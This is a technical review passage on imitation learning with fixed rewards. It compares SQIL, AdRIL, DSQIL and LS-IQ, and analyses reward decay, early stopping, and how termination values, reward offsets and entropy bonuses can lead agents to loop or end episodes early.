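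On small control tasks with 10 demonstrations, the best settings for each method were chosen with equal search budgets. Each method was then retrained with ten seeds for twice as long as in the search, to expose unstable learning. ASAF rose to the expert's level and stayed there. SQIL, GAIL and AIRL all had occasional drops in performance, and were particularly unstable with continuous actions. On the MuJoCo robots, with 25 demonstrations, SQIL was even less stable.

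Barde and colleagues attribute SQIL's drops to reward decay, citing Reddy and colleagues' own description of it. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate decay from other causes. GAIL and AIRL, which learn their rewards, were also unstable. The MuJoCo comparison was also uneven, because GAIL was tuned extensively while SQIL used the soft actor-critic (SAC) settings that had produced the experts. Settings that work well for learning from the true reward may not suit constant rewards of one and zero.

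Swamy and colleagues later saw SQIL suffer what they call a "catastrophic collapse" on HalfCheetah and Ant in the PyBullet simulator. They used 5 demonstrations for HalfCheetah and 20 for Ant, with 500,000 steps of practice and five runs per method. SQIL again used settings similar to those for training the expert. Reddy and colleagues gave feedback on Swamy and colleagues' implementation of SQIL, which makes a simple programming error less likely.

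SQIL does not always collapse. In Ciosek's tests, it worked well with the same amount of practice and 16 demonstrations. In *Extrinsicaly Rewarded Soft Q Imitation Learning with Discriminator*, it averaged 4,637 on HalfCheetah with 32 demonstrations, with a spread of only 162. Repeating one of the failing runs with a much smaller λ_samp would directly test the decay explanation. If decay is the cause, most of the collapse should disappear.

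The tabular examples give some reason to doubt that decay alone can cause a large collapse. In the two-state task, decay weakened the policy but never made the wrong action look better than the right one. A large collapse probably also requires a delayed response from the buffer, errors in the network, or both. With continuous actions, for instance, the network must assign high values to the expert's actions and lower values to nearly identical actions by the agent, and the actor must then follow this uneven value surface.

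### Judging when to stop

Reddy and colleagues reply that decay does no harm in practice if training stops once the squared soft Bellman error converges to a minimum. They support this with learning curves from two random seeds, and note that AIRL also tends to need early stopping. Barde and colleagues object that a user of imitation learning has no reward function, so they cannot measure the agent's performance and stop training when it drops.

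The proposed rule does avoid this objection in one respect, since anyone can compute the Bellman error without the true reward. The difficulty is that a low error doesn't mean good imitation. Take λ_samp = 1, deterministic transitions and a Q-function that fits the data as well as possible. If the expert and the agent have no state-action pair in common, the Q-function can fit every label exactly, so the loss is zero. If the agent matches the expert perfectly, every implied reward is 0.5, which misses the labels of one and of zero by 0.5 each, and the loss is 0.25 + 0.25. In general, the lowest possible loss is

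Σ d_E · d_π / (d_E + d_π) = (1 − χ²)/2

where χ² is the bounded divergence from inverse soft-Q learning. The lowest possible loss therefore rises as the agent improves. In the two-state example, it goes from zero before the agent's buffer contains any stays in A to 0.34 at the self-consistent point.

During training, the loss may first fall as the network fits its targets and then rise as expert-like transitions accumulate. Stopping at the lowest loss could then select an agent that is still easy to tell apart from the expert. Waiting for the loss to level off makes more sense, but does not guarantee that the agent imitates the expert. The earlier solution with every Q-value near 169 had zero loss on the demonstrations and acted at random. In continuous tasks, a flexible network may also fit the ones and zeros separately, in which case the loss is a poor measure of how similar the two buffers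 are.

SQIL's published scores are a weak test of the rule. The Lunar Lander and MuJoCo scores are peaks, and finding a peak requires the true reward. The Car Racing agent trained with almost no decay.

A more promising check is to score the agent with a fixed measure that is not used in its training. One candidate is the nearest-pair reward, which tracked the true score on Hopper in Ciosek's experiments, although that agent was trained on the nearest-pair reward, not with SQIL. Computing the reward from demonstrations held back from training would make the check more independent. However, the reward requires a sensible distance between states, which is hard to define for images.

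### AdRIL

Swamy and colleagues propose to fix SQIL by changing the rewards of old transitions. They say SQIL "hard-codes the discriminator", while their method, AdRIL, updates it as the agent's behavior changes. SQIL's stored labels are indeed fixed, but its effective reward changes with the agent's behavior.

AdRIL starts from a game in which a discriminator is trained to find the function f of state and action whose total differs most between the agent and the expert, and the agent is trained to reduce that difference. If the possible functions include the true reward and the largest average difference per step is ε, the agent's total reward over T steps is at most 2εT below the expert's. This bound grows linearly with T, compared with quadratically for behavioral cloning.

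The discriminator needs no training by gradient descent on a network. If f belongs to a suitable space of functions defined by a kernel, which measures the similarity of two state-action pairs, the best direction for changing f has a closed form. It is the average similarity to the agent's pairs minus the average similarity to the expert's. With a kernel that is one for identical pairs and zero otherwise, the reward for a pair becomes

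its share of the demonstrations − its share of all past rollouts

In each training round, the agent learns with SAC on the current reward and collects new transitions. AdRIL then adds these to the past rollouts and recalculates the reward. If no state ever occurs twice, each expert transition has a reward of one and new behavior has a reward of zero. After k rounds, every transition from an earlier round has a negative reward proportional to 1/k. Each penalty shrinks as the rollouts accumulate, so the total stays about the same.

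When the agent matches the expert, the two shares cancel and the reward is zero, so AdRIL doesn't eliminate decay. Unlike SQIL, AdRIL explicitly penalizes old behavior that the expert did not show and holds the reward fixed during each round. Keeping all past rollouts also reduces the swings described above.

In the 70/30 task at a temperature of one, this reward leads to about 57/43, compared with SQIL's 54/46. The remaining error comes from averaging the discriminator's changes over the rounds. Averaging instead of summing only rescales the reward. Swamy and colleagues say this doesn't affect the optimal policy, which is true without an entropy bonus, but AdRIL uses one. If the changes were summed, the difference in reward between left and right would keep growing until the agent went left 70 percent of the time, and in this example training would settle there.

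AdRIL outperformed GAIL on both PyBullet tasks and didn't collapse. On HalfCheetah, it also learned a strong policy from far less data than BC needed. With 25 demonstrations, however, BC scored 2,083 on HalfCheetah and 2,526 on Ant, close to the experts' 2,154 and 2,585, so neither task requires much recovery from mistakes once data are plentiful.

AdRIL also needs tuning. Swamy and colleagues tried six intervals between reward updates, from 1,250 to 50,000 steps, and kept the shortest because it gave the most stable updates. On Ant, but not on HalfCheetah, they drew half of each batch from the demonstrations. They report that balanced batches help in some environments and do considerable harm in others, and recommend trying both settings. A user without a true reward would have much the same difficulty choosing these settings as choosing when to stop SQIL. Some of AdRIL's advantage in the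 comparison may come from this extra tuning.

### Adding a discriminator to SQIL

*Extrinsicaly Rewarded Soft Q Imitation Learning with Discriminator* keeps SQIL's two buffers and adds a learned reward to both. The method, DSQIL, trains a discriminator D(s,a) to estimate the probability that a pair came from the expert. It then assigns these rewards:

expert transitions: D(s,a)/2 + 1/2
agent transitions: D(s,a)/2

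The derivation resembles SQIL's, except that the penalty applies to the gap between the implied reward and D/2 instead of to the implied reward itself. Completing the square adds 1/(2λ_demo) to the expert's reward, and this added term is one half when λ_demo = 1. The agent then earns some reward for expert-like behavior, which is meant to prevent SQIL's zero rewards from acting as noise later in training.

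For pairs that occur in both buffers, this changes less than it seems to. With equal weights and an ideal discriminator, D equals d_E/(d_E + d_π), and the average of the two rewards for a pair is

D/2 + ½ · d_E/(d_E + d_π) = d_E/(d_E + d_π)

which is SQIL's effective reward. It still falls to 0.5 as the agent matches the expert. What changes is the noise: the two labels for a pair now differ by one half instead of one, so their variance is a quarter as large. That is a partial answer to the objection about random targets, but it does nothing about the decay. The discriminator may also help by generalizing to pairs that resemble the demonstrations without repeating them, which is the usual case in continuous control.

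The experiments compared BC, SQIL and DSQIL on three MuJoCo robots, with 500 episodes of practice for the two methods that use it. These are some of the average scores:

| Task | Demonstrations | BC | SQIL | DSQIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2 | 2,767 | 3,002 | 2,887 |
| Hopper | 32 | 3,241 | 3,288 | 3,273 |
| Walker2d | 2 | 797 | 2,112 | 3,521 |
| Walker2d | 32 | 3,757 | 3,906 | 3,922 |
| HalfCheetah | 2 | 382 | 114 | 99 |
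| HalfCheetah | 8 | 2,622 | 1,874 | 4,515 |
| HalfCheetah | 32 | 3,351 | 4,637 | 4,714 |

DSQIL helped most on the harder tasks when demonstrations were scarce, and made little difference when they were plentiful. The paper says that DSQIL beats SQIL on HalfCheetah with any amount of data, but with two demonstrations both failed and BC did better. With 32 demonstrations, DSQIL learned faster on HalfCheetah, but SQIL learned faster on Hopper and Walker2d because DSQIL's discriminator needed time to become useful.

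As training continued on HalfCheetah, the average reward rose for the agent's transitions and fell for the expert's. The paper warns that longer training might therefore reduce accuracy, although this didn't happen in its own runs. Since SQIL didn't collapse with 32 demonstrations either, the results are better evidence that DSQIL uses demonstrations efficiently than that it prevents collapse.

### Changing and constant rewards in 2025 and 2026

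RIZE, a 2025 method, goes further than DSQIL by making both reward targets adjustable. In DSQIL, the two labels for any given state-action pair always stay half a unit apart. RIZE also differs from SQIL in other ways, so its better scores don't isolate how much decay hurts performance.

Theorists have also turned to rewards that change with the policy. Zhou and colleagues trace this work to online apprenticeship learning, which updates both the reward and the policy with algorithms designed to limit their accumulated error over all rounds. For SQIL, it is still unknown whether gradual updates reliably reach the self-consistent point when a neural network represents Q.

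The original labels are still used, for example in the causal version of SQIL that Tagor and colleagues tested. They argue that their correction to the network's inputs would work for any future imitation method based on soft Q-learning. The correction doesn't affect reward decay, since the agent's expert-like transitions still have a reward of zero.

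## How termination, temperature and reward offsets change the result

In a task that never ends, rewards of 1 and 0 lead to the same policy as rewards of 0.5 and −0.5. This is no longer true when episodes can end, because SQIL gives everything after the last step a value of zero, whatever the rewards are. Ending the episode is therefore worse than continuing if the agent would otherwise collect positive rewards, and better if it would collect negative ones.

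With a discount of 0.99, changing SQIL's rewards from 1 and 0 to 0.5 and −0.5 has the same effect as keeping the original rewards and adding a reward of 50 when the episode ends, however it ends.

### Looping instead of finishing

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) described the problem in GAIL, where a common form of the reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative, so the agent gains by prolonging the episode even when the task is to finish quickly. In the paper's example, the expert moves from a start state to a middle state and then to the goal, which ends the episode. The agent can also step back from the middle to the start and repeat the first move. If stepping back earns nothing and the discount is 0.99, the direct route has a higher return than a route with one extra loop only when the first move's reward is less than about 2 percent of the last move's.

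SQIL fails the same test. If the agent's buffer contains only the route with one extra loop and λ_samp = 1, the effective rewards are 0.5 for the first move, 0.67 for the last and zero for stepping back. Without an entropy bonus, the total discounted rewards are:

| Rewards for expert and agent | Direct route | One extra loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1.16 | 1.64 |
| 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.17 | −0.33 |

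*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) works out a similar case for the indicator reward. The agent stops one step short of the goal and then alternates forever between a wrong action and an expert action. This loop has a higher return than finishing whenever the discount factor is above 0.618. At 0.99, the loop's return is 49.7, compared with 1 for finishing. If the rewards are 1 and −1 instead, finishing has the higher return at any discount factor.

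Larger rewards don't remove the incentive to loop, because they multiply the value of the loop and of the last step by the same factor. A tiny λ_samp doesn't remove it either, since it brings SQIL's effective reward closer to the indicator reward that Jena and colleagues analyzed.

A negative offset works when only success can end an episode. Scherer and colleagues use the simulator's success signal to trigger the absorbing state in their robot manipulation tasks. They warn that positive imitation rewards can lead an agent to prolong the episode without completing such a task, so they bound the learned reward and shift it to keep it negative.

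### Crashing instead of recovering

When failure also ends the episode, a negative offset can make failure attractive. Consider a car on an endless circuit. The agent already drives like the expert on the road, but it has slid off and needs ten steps to get back. It could also crash on the next step. With λ_samp = 1 and rewards of 1 and 0, each step on the road has an effective reward of 0.5 and each step off it has zero. Subtracting 0.5 makes these zero and −0.5. Again without entropy, the two choices are worth:

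| Rewards | Value after a crash | Drive back | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 45.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 and −0.5 | 0 | −4.8 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 and −0.5 | −50 | −4.8 | −50 |

In the second row, the agent does better by crashing. In the third row, crashing has the same value as earning −0.5 forever, so the gap between the two choices returns to 45.2.

SQIL's convention of assigning zero value after an episode ends is therefore reasonable when the agent fails, since a reward of zero forever has a value of zero. It is wrong when the expert ends the episode by succeeding, because a reward of one forever has a value of 100, but SQIL's target for the expert's last step is only 1. If we use 100 in the three-state example, the last move's average target becomes 66.7, and the direct route has a higher value than the extra loop (66.5 versus 65.7).

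### Entropy against the last step

The entropy bonus makes the problem much worse, because the agent collects it on every step and loses it when the episode ends. With four actions, a temperature of one and a discount of 0.99, an agent that wanders at random for ever without any reward has a soft value of

log 4 / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 139

Suppose the agent is next to the goal. One move ends the episode and the other three lead back into a large open area. The table compares finishing with moving away and never coming back, if the agent hasn't yet made the finishing move itself:

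| Rewards | Temperature | Value of the goal state | Finish | Wander for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 137.2 |
| 0.5 and −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 87.2 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.001 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | −36.3 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 137.2 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 100 plus entropy | 237.2 | 137.2 |

At a temperature of one, symmetric rewards of 0.5 and −0.5 do not make finishing better than wandering, because the entropy of 1.39 per step is greater than the penalty of 0.5. But they require a smaller reduction in temperature. Finishing beats wandering at any temperature below about 0.37 with these rewards, but only below about 0.007 with rewards of 1 and 0. Lowering the temperature to 0.007 is equivalent to raising the reward from 1 to about 137 at a temperature of one. The last row treats the goal as an ordinary state in which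 the agent keeps choosing among four actions forever. The agent then loses no entropy by finishing, so the comparison depends only on the rewards.

The figure of 139 is an upper limit because random play often ends in a crash. But even ten steps of random play before a crash are worth about 13, far more than the 1 for finishing.

*Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) demonstrates the effect in ordinary reinforcement learning with SAC. Its simplest task is a chain of five positions. The agent loses 0.05 per step until it reaches the far end, where the episode stops. At a temperature of 0.2, a random policy earns an entropy bonus of about 0.14 per step, so each step has a net reward of about 0.09 and the agent earns more by not finishing. With the temperature fixed at 0.2, SAC made hardly any progress. When the algorithm could lower the temperature, the agent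 eventually succeeded every time, but it needed more training.

The same thing happened in a less artificial task, in which a two-legged robot is supposed to walk forward. The robot learned to do the splits and stay in place, which earned it the entropy bonus until the time limit. The bonus had mostly faded by 1.2 million steps, but the robot was still unlearning this behavior at two million.

Yu and colleagues recommend leaving entropy out of the Q-function's targets and using it only when updating the policy. Another option is to subtract the running average of the entropy bonus. Either change would take SQIL further from the soft Q-functions in its derivation. The SQIL implementation in the `imitation` library has no entropy bonus, so it avoids this problem, although its agent can still loop.

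With continuous actions, the bias can also reverse, because a narrow distribution has negative entropy. SAC commonly targets an entropy of −1 per action dimension, or −17 for the simulated Humanoid with its 17 joints. At that entropy and any temperature above about 0.06, the entropy term subtracts more at each step than the largest reward SQIL can give, so the agent would get a higher return by falling over and ending the episode.

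Including entropy in the targets doesn't always change the result much. On the walking robots Hopper, Ant and Walker2d, where a fall ends the episode, Yu and colleagues got nearly the same learning curves with and without it.

### Lunar Lander and the weight of one millionth

With a tabular Q, a small λ_samp would hardly change the comparison between finishing and wandering. Transitions that only the agent produces have zero reward at any weight, so with enough training wandering would still be worth up to 139. The weight affects only the finishing move, whose effective reward stays near 1 instead of falling to 0.5.

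A neural network may behave differently because it has to learn the large value of wandering over many updates. Outside the demonstrated states, those updates come only from the agent's transitions. When these transitions are weighted by one millionth, they have very little effect compared with the demonstrations, which move the value of the last step toward 1.

This could explain why SQIL used such a small weight in Lunar Lander, where the agent has four actions and a successful landing ends the episode. This is only an inference, and Reddy and colleagues might instead have chosen the weight to prevent reward decay. Yu and colleagues' results offer a little indirect support for the first explanation, since SAC did better on a continuous version of Lunar Lander when its temperature started at 0.1 instead of 1.

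### Whether SQIL is sensitive in practice

Reddy and colleagues argue that SQIL is not sensitive to the value it assigns to termination. Their experiments include tasks where ending the episode is always bad, such as walking without falling, and tasks where success requires ending it, such as landing. SQIL did well on both kinds of task with a termination reward of zero.

The argument is weaker than it sounds, because the experiments never varied the termination reward. Lunar Lander is also the only clear example among the tasks tested where success ends the episode, and it is the one with the weight of one millionth. In Humanoid, Breakout and Space Invaders, a bias toward staying alive helps.

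The same point affects the main comparison on Atari, which is between SQIL and the corrected GAIL. The correction removed GAIL's bias toward survival. SQIL still has such a bias because its rewards are never negative, and its entropy bonus adds to the incentive to survive. Survival is also the aim in these games.

Kostrikov and colleagues showed the bias in GAIL directly by running it on Hopper with an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 for everything. The agent had no information about the expert, but the constant positive reward was enough to teach it to stay upright. It scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score and more than behavioral cloning achieved. On tasks where a simulated robot arm had to reach or push a block quickly, GAIL with the same form of reward failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations. It learned quickly once the discriminator also learned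 a reward for the absorbing state.

That remedy is limited because every episode leads to the same absorbing state, so a good ending and a bad one share a value. Jena and colleagues tested grid worlds in which the agent could also end the episode by touching lava or opening the wrong door. An on-policy version of Kostrikov and colleagues' method converged to poor policies there, as did GAIL with an always-negative reward. A reward that can take either sign, log D − log(1 − D), did better. But Kostrikov and colleagues point out that this reward is mostly negative early in training, when the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent from the expert, so agents often learn to end the episode early.

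### How LS-IQ handles endings

Al-Hafez and colleagues found a related fault in IQ-Learn, which also sets the value after termination to zero. They tested it on a small task in which a point mass starts in one of four squares and must reach an area in the middle. Entering a forbidden zone, which the expert never does, ends the episode. With the value set to zero, the agent did not reach the goal consistently, because entering the zone brought only a single step's penalty, but it solved the task when the absorbing state's value was corrected.

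The correction is simple because the rewards are fixed. When a transition ends the episode, its target is the value of receiving the same reward forever, which is r_max/(1 − γ) for an expert transition and r_min/(1 − γ) for an agent transition. The offset is then irrelevant again, at least without entropy, because shifting both rewards by a constant changes the value of ending the episode by the same amount as every other value. The target is assigned to the final transition rather than to a shared absorbing state. If Q were a table, a successful landing that appears in both buffers would therefore get an average of the two targets, while a crash that only the agent produces would get the lower one.

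Kostrikov and colleagues had tried a closed-form value of this kind with their learned reward and found it much less stable, probably because dividing by 1 − γ multiplies every change in the learned reward by 100 at a discount of 0.99. Fixed rewards avoid this problem because they don't change during training.

LS-IQ's fixed target for demonstrated transitions also handles the end of expert episodes, because the last step has the same target as all the others.

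LS-IQ also clips the target network's output to the range that correct Q-values without entropy can take. If rewards lie between r_min and r_max, that range is r_min/(1 − γ) to r_max/(1 − γ), which would be 0 to 100 for SQIL's rewards. Soft values can fall outside this range, as the value of 139 for random wandering does, so Al-Hafez and colleagues derive the method for Q-functions without entropy and estimate future entropy separately.

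Al-Hafez and colleagues tested the absorbing-state value and the clipping on Humanoid, with rewards of 2 and −2 and no fixed targets. With both changes, the agent learned the task, and the Q-values of transitions that ended an episode settled near the correct −200. With clipping alone, those Q-values averaged between −2 and −6, and some runs failed. In the failed runs, ordinary steps had Q-values about as low as those for falling over, or lower, so the agent had little reason to stay up. With neither change, which they describe as SQIL with symmetric rewards, the Q-values exploded and the results varied widely, although some runs did reasonably well.

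This is the closest thing to a direct test of the reward offset in SQIL, and it shows that symmetric rewards can fail when falling ends the episode. It doesn't include rewards of 1 and 0, which should do better on this task because they favor survival.

In a separate ablation with five demonstrations, the version with fixed expert targets performed best. That version also capped the entropy bonus in demonstrated states, which mattered most on Humanoid, where the temperature was high.

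*RAPID* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) adapted LS-IQ to drones that fly fast among trees, where an episode can end at the goal or in a collision. A reward of 2 for the expert's endings made training unstable, because the agent could earn a high reward for reaching a terminal state even when it was dangerously close to an obstacle. Kim and colleagues changed the two rewards to 0 and −2 and computed the value of endings in closed form. In the densest test forest, their average progress score was 58, compared with 32 for a version of LS-IQ that used 2 and −2 and learned the value of endings by repeated updates. Because they made both changes together, the gain can't be credited to either one alone. The correct offset evidently still has to be found for each task, even with a method designed to make it irrelevant.

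### Checks before using constant rewards in an episodic task

The choice of rewards depends first on what can end an episode, both in the demonstrations and for the agent. If only failure ends it, rewards of 1 and 0 are a sensible start. If only success ends it, the expert's last step needs a larger target, such as 1/(1 − γ), or all rewards need to be negative. If either can end it, the program should assign each ending its own value. When a time limit ends the episode, the target should still include the value of the next state, because the agent could have continued.

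The next check is to compare the entropy bonus with the reward. For discrete actions, the most entropy bonus an agent can collect by wandering is the temperature times the log of the number of actions, divided by 1 − γ. If this is well above the target for the expert's last step, the agent has a reason not to finish. For continuous actions, the check uses the entropy target, which may be negative. Programs that tune the temperature automatically also need this check at the starting temperature, because the walking robot's bad behavior continued long after the bonus had faded.

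Two short training runs can reveal most of the remaining problems. The first uses rewards of 0.5 and −0.5 instead of 1 and 0. If the policy changes much, the treatment of episode termination probably matters, although different initial Q-values could also contribute. The second gives every transition the same reward and uses no demonstrations, like the untrained discriminator on Hopper. If that agent performs almost as well as the imitator, the demonstrations contribute little.

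Episode length is a useful warning sign during training that doesn't require the true reward. Episodes much longer than the expert's suggest that the agent is looping, and much shorter ones suggest that it has found a way to end the episode early. Logging the Q-values of transitions that end in failure separately from the rest also helps, because in the Humanoid tests the failed runs were those in which the two groups' Q-values had become hard to tell apart.
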